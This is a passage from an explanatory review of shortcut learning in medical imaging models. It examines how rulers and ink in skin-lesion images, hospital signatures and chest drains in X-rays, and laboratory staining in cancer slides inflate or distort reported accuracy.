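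The usual citation for the story is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary that answers two letters about AI in dermatology. Weird Universe's *AI and the ruler* identifies it as the original source, but the interview with The Daily Beast came first. Three of the commentary's five authors had also worked on the Stanford network. The commentary mentions the ruler while arguing that training images should include the variety found in practice, such as odd angles, blur, changes in lighting, pen marks and rulers.

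These accounts are first-hand testimony from people who knew the network well, and the mechanism is plausible. But they report an observation rather than an experiment, and none says how many images contained rulers, how much more often the lesions in those images were malignant, or how much a ruler changed the network's estimate.

Other writers have overstated the observation. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes the effect accurately but presents it as the result of "one study", citing a paper that it also cites as evidence of accuracy similar to dermatologists'. In a post listed by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research papers, the cardiologist Eric Topol places the ruler "in the @Nature 2017 skin cancer paper" and calls it the classic example of a medical network being fooled.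 In popular versions of the story, the program detected only rulers.

Nothing the Stanford group has published supports that last version. A network can give some weight to rulers and still base most of its answers on the lesion. Esteva and colleagues published saliency maps for nine example images. These maps estimate how much each pixel influenced the answer, and the influential pixels were clearly concentrated on the lesions. Nine images are far too few to rule out a problem that affects only pictures with rulers. To find out how much the rulers contributed to the match with dermatologists, someone would have to score the network separately on images with rulers and images without them.

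### The same moles with and without ink

A Heidelberg group that included Haenssle ran a much better test. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) examined a network approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They then drew beside the same lesions with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use to mark skin, and photographed them again. For a third set, they cropped the images by hand to remove the ink and leave little but the lesion.

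The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Moles cleared, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The fall in specificity was statistically significant (P < 0.001). The rise in sensitivity came from detecting one more melanoma and could easily be due to chance. The share of the device's alarms that were correct fell from 56% on the unmarked images to 28% on the marked ones.

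Every lesion appeared in both the marked and unmarked sets, as in the paired-image test of labels on tissue slides, so differences between lesions could not explain the result. If the researchers had instead taken marked and unmarked photographs from hospital files, the marked moles might have looked more worrying to begin with, and the device might have been responding to that. The researchers also marked all the lesions, whether or not they looked suspicious. Small differences in lighting or camera position between the two photographs are possible, but they are unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms. Heat maps of the device's answers also linked the false alarms to the blue marks.

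The cropped images are a less clean comparison, because cropping also removes other surroundings and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the unmarked images. If cropping had removed only the ink, the results should have been the same, so either of the other changes could have helped.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity, so looking only at the AUC could understate the effect of the ink. Of the 2,461 pairs of a melanoma and a mole (23 × 107), the device ranked about 76 in the wrong order without ink and about 192 with it. Ink generally raised the scores of marked lesions, so the ranking stayed mostly the same while many moles crossed the threshold for an alarm. A clinic that marked every lesion could recover some of the lost specificity by raising the threshold, but if it marked only some lesions, no single threshold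 would suit both kinds of image.

The device did well before the researchers added ink, so it had learned something about melanoma. In 2023, members of the same group published a prospective study in which dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly better when they worked with a market-approved network, as HCPLive reports. A model may be useful in practice and still fail when the skin is marked with ink.

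The cause of this weakness is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. Their experiment shows that ink changes the network's answers, but it does not test that explanation. They recommend keeping skin markings out of images intended for a network, which takes almost no extra effort if the doctor takes the photograph before marking the skin.

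### Six scale bars

Winkler, Sies and colleagues ran a similar experiment on scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscopes put in the image. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved network from the German company FotoFinder that was trained on more than 150,000 images. They took dermoscopic images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas and digitally added bars in the styles of different manufacturers. This gave them one set without bars and six sets with a different bar in each, or 910 images in total. Because they added the bars by computer, the rest of each picture stayed the same, which made the comparison better controlled than photographing a lesion twice.

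Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. None of the six bars changed its sensitivity significantly. Four of them reduced its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classified all 107 moles as melanomas. The other two bars did not change its specificity significantly.

Only two of the six bars significantly reduced the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. At 0.520, the network was little better than chance at ranking melanomas above moles, and no change of threshold would make it useful.

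"Rulers" is too broad a name for the problem. A developer who tested only one of the two harmless bars might have announced that scale bars did not affect the network, and a hospital with different equipment would then have received a product that gave false alarms. The study can't show why the bars had different effects. The network may have learned to associate certain bars with melanoma, perhaps because a clinic that treats many melanomas used that equipment. It may also have responded badly to a pattern rarely or never seen in training. In that case the bar would not be a shortcut, since it would not have predicted anything in the training data, but the patient with the harmless mole would still get a false alarm.

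Other networks have similar weaknesses. In *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), researchers trained several networks with techniques meant to make them ignore ink and rulers. The techniques made the networks more robust, but surgical marks and rulers still reduced the performance of every network tested.

### What the public collections contain

Many developers train on images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the largest public archive of dermoscopic images. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) catalogued the defects in the 25,331 images of ISIC's 2019 contest. They searched for ink and dark borders by eye and used software to find hair and rulers, correcting its mistakes by hand. They found dark borders or corners in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%).

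Ink is the rarest of the three defects in this collection, although it gets most of the attention. Wegley and colleagues do not break the totals down by diagnosis, so we can't tell from them whether any of the defects is a useful clue. But they have published a map of the affected pixels for each image, so anyone can count how often each defect appears with each ISIC diagnosis.

*Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) gives the frequency of ink by diagnosis for 12,563 ordinary clinical photographs, with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. Doctors had used the ink to mark where they would take a biopsy. It appeared in 58% of melanoma images and 48% of mole images, but also in 74% of images of basal cell carcinoma and 76% of images of actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage that can become cancer. Ink was therefore a weak clue for melanoma over a mole, but a clue against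 melanoma when the alternative was another common skin cancer.

The researchers trained one network on these images as they were. They trained a second on a selection where 66% of the images in every class had ink, so ink could not help predict the class, and a third only on images with ink. If the first network had relied heavily on ink for its accuracy, the second should have done noticeably worse. The average AUC across the classes was 0.757 for the first, 0.746 for the second and 0.753 for the third. These differences are tiny, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

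The networks differed more in a harsher test, in which Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink, including the lesion and the skin, with a uniform colour. The first network gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the images. The second changed its answer to "Other" for 79% of them, which is more sensible because "Other" was the closest available option to giving no diagnosis. This suggests that balancing the ink affected the network's behaviour, even though the AUC hardly changed. But an image with no skin in it is so unlike the training data that a network's answer may not reveal much about how it classifies a normal photograph.

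In saliency maps, the first network seemed to treat ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. Both had less ink than most other classes, so differences in how often ink appears do not obviously explain the result. Pfau and colleagues propose that ink may look like dark pigment, but say that this needs further experiments. Balancing the ink made the network's reliance on it more similar across classes, but the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). Overall, the study provides some evidence that ink affected the network, but little evidence that it inflated the score.

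Dark corners may matter more. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell moles from melanomas, using images from the public collection HAM10000. On images from a Portuguese hospital, most of which had black corners, these networks had a sensitivity of 95.5% but a specificity of only 30.9%. Cropping the images just enough to remove the corners raised specificity to 65.8% and barely changed sensitivity.

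The researchers did the same with networks trained on images from the ISIC's 2017 contest. For these networks, cropping raised specificity from 85.4% to 89.4% but reduced sensitivity from 82% to 67.5%. The researchers think both sets of networks associated black corners with melanoma, to different degrees, but they could not be sure because cropping also changes the resolution and may cut off part of a lesion.

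They then tried a more thorough remedy, using a separate network to outline the lesion and software to blank out everything around it before training and testing. The table gives the mean balanced accuracy over five training runs.

| Training images | Test | Whole image | Lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Internal | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM10000 | External | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| ISIC | Internal | 80.0% | 77.1% |
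| ISIC | External | 77.6% | 78.2% |

For both collections, the surroundings helped the networks a little on images from the same source and were useless or harmful on images from elsewhere. We would expect this if the surroundings contained shortcuts, though the difference for ISIC on the external test is too small to mean much. Removing the surroundings doesn't remove hair or a ruler that lies across the lesion, and it made the networks do worse on images from two German hospitals, possibly because the lesions were poorly outlined.

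In work cited by *CAMEO* (2026), Bissoto and colleagues found that networks remained fairly accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the images. With the central 70% of each picture gone, a network still had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on whole images. Some of that accuracy may be legitimate, because Maron and colleagues point out that skin cancer is more common on sun-damaged or aged skin, and a dermatologist would use that information too. The 0.74 is therefore an upper limit on what the artefacts contributed in that test, and their actual contribution could be much lower.

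*CAMEO* also reports that heat maps of a network's answers consistently highlight a ruler in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. The ruler may not have affected the diagnosis, however, because the mapping method responds strongly to any sharp, high-contrast edge.

### Are marked lesions really more suspicious?

One could argue that ink and rulers are good evidence, because dermatologists use them when a lesion worries them, and dermatologists are often right. It would then be reasonable for a network to raise its estimate of the probability of melanoma when it detects a ruler.

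The premise is probably true in many clinics, and it explains how the link gets into the training data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* acknowledges a similar theoretical risk, that doctors are more likely to outline thick melanomas. The researchers still kept marked images in their data. They thought ink was probably less of a problem than in the Heidelberg study, because all of their lesions needed surgery and none was benign.

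But the defence does not fit the Heidelberg results. Those researchers marked every lesion, so the ink contained no information about which ones were suspicious, yet the device cleared only 49 moles with ink, compared with 90 without it. The size of that change is also hard to justify. In the photographs that Pfau and colleagues used, ink raised the odds of melanoma rather than a mole by a factor of 58/48, or about 1.2, which would raise a 20% chance of melanoma to about 23%. The device's training images may have had a stronger link between ink and melanoma, but a doctor would need a very good reason to change so many diagnoses because of a pen mark.

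Even where the link is strong, a ruler reflects a doctor's opinion, as a pen mark on a tissue slide does. Novoa and colleagues hoped to turn their network into a smartphone app. If someone photographed a mole at home with a ruler beside it to show its size, the network would treat the ruler as a sign of a dermatologist's opinion, even though no dermatologist had given one.

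## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital or the treatment

In November 2017, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *CheXNet* that a neural network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images. They trained the network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

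Other researchers soon rebuilt the network and tested it in ways the Stanford group had not. They found that networks of this kind could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and were much better at detecting collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated. The original comparison had other problems, but neither finding disproves it, because it was about pneumonia and used X-rays from a single hospital.

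### CheXNet and the four radiologists

The Stanford group set aside 420 X-rays for the test. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, independently recorded whether each one showed pneumonia. Like CheXNet, they had only the frontal view and no other information about the patient.

The researchers had no outside evidence, such as a laboratory test, of which patients had pneumonia, so they treated each reader's answers as the truth in turn. They scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, and averaged the results. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435. The radiologists averaged 0.387 and ranged from 0.356 to 0.442, so one of them did slightly better than CheXNet. CheXNet's lead over the average was narrowly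 statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084).

These scores measure agreement, not accuracy. The F1 score for two readers is the same whichever of them counts as the truth, so we can use the published averages to work out how well the readers agreed with each other. The average score was about 0.37 between two radiologists and 0.435 between a radiologist and CheXNet. A network that had learned from thousands of radiologists' reports might score higher because its answers are a good compromise between those of readers with different habits, even if it finds no more pneumonia than they do.

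The training labels had a different weakness. A program had extracted them from the written reports, and the Stanford group counted an X-ray as positive only if "pneumonia" was among its labels. But as Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge, a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough may write "pneumonia" where another would write a vaguer term such as "infiltration" or "consolidation". Two nearly identical images could therefore have opposite labels because of clinical information that isn't in either image.

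Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, add that signs on an X-ray are necessary for a diagnosis of pneumonia but not sufficient, because the patient must also have suitable symptoms. CheXNet learned to predict whether a report would mention pneumonia rather than to diagnose it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, also found errors in the collection, including wrongly entered ages and an entirely grey image. Errors in the training labels can't have favoured CheXNet directly, since the radiologists labelled the test images themselves, but they make it harder to know what the network learned.

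### The same network at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet to see whether it would work at other hospitals. They used the NIH collection as well as 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC for pneumonia on images not used in training.

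| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their results in Indiana did not differ significantly from their internal results, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could easily have missed a real drop.

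The network trained on both hospitals' data (bottom row) did better on the pooled test images than on either hospital's images alone. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 on those from NIH and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. Combining two hospitals' data sounds like good practice, and a developer who did so might have reported only the 0.931.

### How the hospital predicts the disease

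A program that labelled every Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia and every NIH X-ray as pneumonia-free, without analysing the lungs, would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the pooled test set. That set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the overall pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would show pneumonia. The program would flag 2,870 of these 3,135 cases, a sensitivity of 92%, and correctly clear about 21,800 of the 27,300 images without pneumonia, a specificity of 80%. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

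Zech and colleagues calculated the program's exact AUC on their test set as 0.861. This is higher than the AUC of any of their networks within a single hospital, even though the program uses no medical knowledge. Its AUC would be 0.5 at either hospital alone, because it would give every patient there the same answer.

The network trained on images from both hospitals seems to have relied partly on recognising the hospital and partly on detecting pneumonia. In almost three quarters of the pairs that determine the pooled AUC, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH. A network that can recognise the hospital ranks nearly all of those pairs correctly.

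To test this explanation, the researchers created five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every dataset but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each dataset. The second column of the table is calculated from the rates in the same way as the 0.86 above.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana test |
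|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks scored higher on the internal test when the hospitals' disease rates differed more, whichever hospital had the higher rate, but they did not improve on the external test in Indiana. When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed little besides the rates. The Indiana scores also look lower for the networks trained on unequal rates, which would mean that relying on the shortcut made them learn less about the disease itself, but the Indiana test had only 39 cases, so the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

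It can be reasonable for a network to use the hospital as evidence, because a sensible doctor also takes account of how common a disease is there, and a patient at Mount Sinai was more likely to have a report that mentioned pneumonia. But doctors at Mount Sinai already know where they work. They need help to tell which of their patients have pneumonia, and on that task the network's AUC was 0.805.

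Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test so that the network would detect about 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled images, the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals correctly classified 71% of those without pneumonia as negative. In Indiana it did so for 23%, and only 1.3% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia.

### What gave the hospital away

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital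 with at least 95% certainty. The clues probably included differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. Tissue slides also contain features that identify the hospital they came from.

Using data from one hospital doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

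*Mask of Truth* describes networks trained on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with a box covering the lungs in each image. The networks still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray. The researchers did not identify the cues the networks used, and some may be real signs of illness outside the lungs.

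The pneumonia rates may also be partly artificial. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser rule than the other collections used. The patients differed too. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. A network could therefore have improved its predictions by recognising differences in labelling as well as in how sick the patients were.

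### COVID-19 and images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients for training networks. Many took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. The disease rates in the two sources were effectively 100% and 0%, so a program that recognised only the source would have a perfect AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach to see what such networks learned. Their positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays, collected mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their negative images from the NIH collection. They built a second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, from two Spanish collections covering the same region. They trained networks on each dataset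 and tested them on both.

DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99 on both internal tests, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the external ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, says accuracy fell by half, which would be a much larger drop.

In the Spanish dataset, about 58% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, which hospitals mostly use for sicker patients, compared with 4.7% of the other images. A program that recognised only the view would have had an AUC of about 0.77 on this dataset. The dataset was also weak because its negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positive ones came from several hospitals.

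A network might also fail on images from elsewhere for reasons other than shortcut learning. Authors tend to choose clear cases for the figures in their papers, whereas the Spanish positive labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the external test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, and simpler networks had the same problem.

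To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps and trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the left and right markers and the borders of the image. The saliency maps often highlighted the markers, the edges, the diaphragm and arrows drawn on the published figures.

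The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network had put the negative image's chance of COVID-19 at about one in a million. With the positive image's marker, the estimate rose to about 50%. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive image was still about 99% after the marker swap, so the network used more than the marker. The test covered only one pair of X-rays, but it is direct evidence that the marker changed the network's estimate.

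Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, ran a more extreme experiment with artificial marks. They assigned a symbol to each of five chest conditions and added symbols to 90% of their training X-rays, matching the true labels nine times out of ten. When every test image with a condition had the right symbol, the network's average AUC was 1.000. When the symbols were only on images without the condition, it was 0.001. Extra training on a small set of clean images barely helped, giving AUCs of 0.992 and 0.012.

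But before the extra training, the same network had an AUC of 0.872 on images with no symbols, about the same as a network trained without symbols (0.866). Although it had learned the real signs of disease, it almost always based its prediction on the symbol when one was present.

External validation can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both new and old hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in men in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, and even the external AUCs may have been inflated.

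Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 network developed on a more ordinary dataset, X-rays of 9,860 patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76, and it fell to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. Both figures are well below the earlier 0.99, but they aren't strictly comparable with it because the patients and images differ.

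In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), which appeared in a journal in 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies and, in the 2020 version, examined 61 in detail. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models his team studied was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it in patient care or only for research.

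### The drain beside the collapsed lung

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain is visible on X-rays, and many patients have further X-rays while it is in place. A collection labelled from reports will count these images as pneumothorax, even though doctors have already found and treated it.

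Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a version of CheXNet that Zech had rebuilt to detect all 14 conditions in the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had one.

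| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and a treated one is usually under control. A patient who arrives in the emergency department with a newly collapsed lung has no drain, so the 0.77 is a better guide than the 0.87 to how the network would perform there. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a network might miss such patients because they had no tube.

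Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. If they compared both groups with the same images of people without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 (with drains) and 0.77 (without), weighted by group size, or about 0.91. In the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used for the NIH test set, 63% had drains, which would give 0.88. With either share, most of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated, which raises the overall score.

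The gap doesn't prove that the network was detecting drains, because some cases are harder than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture network that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, with no shortcut involved. Lung collapses without drains might be smaller on average, and the researchers believed that labels were more reliable for images with drains. Comparing the network's output on each image before and after digitally removing the drain would give better evidence. Still, the shortcut is a plausible explanation, since a tube is easier to detect than a thin rim of air.

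The CheXNet paper includes a collapsed lung among its examples of successful diagnoses. The caption credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung, but also mentions that the patient had a chest tube. A heat map that highlights that side of the chest can't easily show whether the network was using the lung or the tube.

### Later tests with and without drains

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues found the same pattern in CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). Two data science students labelled drains in the X-rays until they had 300 that showed a collapsed lung with a drain. The researchers trained networks on 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on equal numbers of X-rays with a collapsed lung and X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The average AUC was 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs had drains, 0.81 when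 half did, and 0.77 when none did.

On NIH images, the same networks had an AUC of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the cue also works at a new hospital. An external test that mixed treated and untreated patients would therefore partly hide the problem. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images of the same kind raised all the scores, but reduced the gap between results with and without drains on CheXpert only from 0.10 to 0.08.

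Newer chest models are trained on X-rays together with the radiologists' reports, and Palepu and Beam's experiment gave some reason to hope that this would help. With reversed symbols, a network trained on images and text had an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.012 for the ordinary network. But Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models on NIH images and found that five did worse on collapsed lungs without drains. The difference was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scale is based on how many alarms are correct at different thresholds, so these figures aren't differences in AUC. According to the abstract, all six models did worse, but in the results CXR-CLIP is an exception. That model had done no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another collection,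 so its result is weak evidence about the effect of drains.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in 2026. They trained a new final layer on NIH images for MedCLIP, one of the six models, and left its image-processing layers unchanged. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

This result can't show that MedCLIP relies on drains less than older networks do. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared collapsed lungs with drains to other X-rays with drains, and collapsed lungs without drains to other X-rays without them. If so, the drain couldn't have helped the model within either group, because everyone in the group had one or nobody did. The earlier studies tested older networks on X-rays where the drain was available as a clue.

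The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had supplied the labels for X-rays without a collapsed lung. The researchers inspected five of these images and found drains in three that the program had marked as having none.

Researchers who want to know whether a model can find an untreated collapsed lung must still often first work out which patients have been treated with a drain, because those labels are missing. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (April 2026) describes an AI coding agent that had to build a drain detector before its users could study the shortcut in NIH images. The paper reports that the detector was 97.1% accurate on a held-out set, but acknowledges that the detector's labels for other images may contain errors. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a similar detector for CheXpert, which had an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 test images. Its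 developers discarded every image for which the detector's result was uncertain.

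## Cancer slides without ink: hospital signatures and correlated biomarkers

Washing the glass or leaving out marked slides removes pen marks from the data, but other shortcuts remain. Even unmarked tissue slides look different from one hospital to another, so a model may learn to recognise the hospital, as networks for chest X-rays did. Some biological features of tumours also tend to occur together, so a model trained to predict one can score well by detecting another.

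Much of the evidence comes from models that predict a mutation, a protein or a patient's survival from an ordinary slide. In CAMELYON16, by contrast, the pathologists and algorithms had to decide whether cancer was present. Pathologists usually can't see a mutation under the microscope, so they order a molecular test, and a model that predicts mutations should be compared with that test. Its failure is weak evidence that cancer detectors fail too.

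### What a hospital adds to a slide

A laboratory turns a piece of tissue into a digital image in several steps, all of which vary. It either freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. A technician cuts thin sections and stains them with hematoxylin (purplish blue) and eosin (pink). The colours depend on the recipe and how long each dye stays on the tissue. Scanners also differ in calibration, resolution and image compression.

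For each of six types of cancer, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital or other institution had submitted each slide in the public archive TCGA (The Cancer Genome Atlas). The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for one kind of lung cancer to 0.998 for one kind of kidney cancer.

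Hospitals also treat different patients, so the networks might have been detecting differences in the tumours. To check, Howard and colleagues trained another network to identify the institution from clinical facts, such as the patient's age and the tumour's stage. Its AUC averaged only 0.623, so the mix of patients explains little of the result, unless the slides show differences between patients that the clinical records don't.

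An experiment with slides from a single hospital supports the same conclusion. Howard and colleagues used slides from 69 breast cancer patients at the University of Pittsburgh and trained networks to tell 23 chosen slides from the rest. They gave some of the 23 an artificial staining fault, and varied how many came from tumours without oestrogen receptors, a biological difference that is easy to detect in tissue. As more of the chosen slides had the staining fault, the biological difference had less effect on the networks' performance. When all 23 had the fault, the AUC was 1.00.

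The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every slide to match a common standard. It didn't work very well here. Even the most effective version, which turned the images grey, only reduced the AUC in the Pittsburgh experiment to 0.934. For the real institutions in TCGA, the average AUC stayed above 0.850 with every method. Normalisation changes an image's colours but does little to its texture, which also varied between institutions.

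A network can pick up the signature without being trained on images of tissue. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a test on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained only on pictures of non-medical objects were enough to identify the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers in TCGA, raised this to more than 86%. Part of that accuracy could come from real differences between cancers, if some institutions sent only certain kinds. Still, the second network's features clearly contained information about where the slides came from, even after it was trained to classify cancers.

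### Keeping the hospitals apart

As with the chest X-rays, a hospital signature does no harm if the condition the model is predicting is equally common at every hospital. In TCGA, the rates differ a lot. Howard and colleagues found that tumour stage varied significantly between institutions in all six cancers. In breast cancer, there were also significant differences in patients' ancestry, the tumours' hormone receptors and mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours. Most patients' disease progressed within three years at only two of the institutions that sent 20 or more breast cancer slides. A model could therefore predict passably well whether a patient's disease will progress by recognising the laboratory that stained the slide.

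Researchers who have only one collection of slides often test a model by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, three groups, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each group has been the test group. If they divide the patients at random, slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and test groups, and the hospital's signature helps the model on the test.

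Howard and colleagues propose preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients into the same group so that the model is always tested on hospitals it hasn't seen. Because hospitals vary in size, a careless division could put nearly all the patients with a rare mutation into one group. For example, if six hospitals had 300 patients in total, 90 with a mutation and 210 without, a good division into three groups would give each group 30 patients with the mutation and 70 without.

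| Group | Hospitals | With the mutation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and F | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | B and C | 20 + 10 = 30 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| 3 | D and E | 20 + 10 = 30 | 50 + 20 = 70 |

With dozens of hospitals, nobody could find such a division by hand, so Howard and colleagues use quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, to make the groups as even as possible. The groups were perfectly balanced for 32 of the 58 features they examined and seriously uneven for 7. All 7 were in bowel cancer, where fewer institutions had contributed. No method can balance the groups if one hospital supplied most of the cases.

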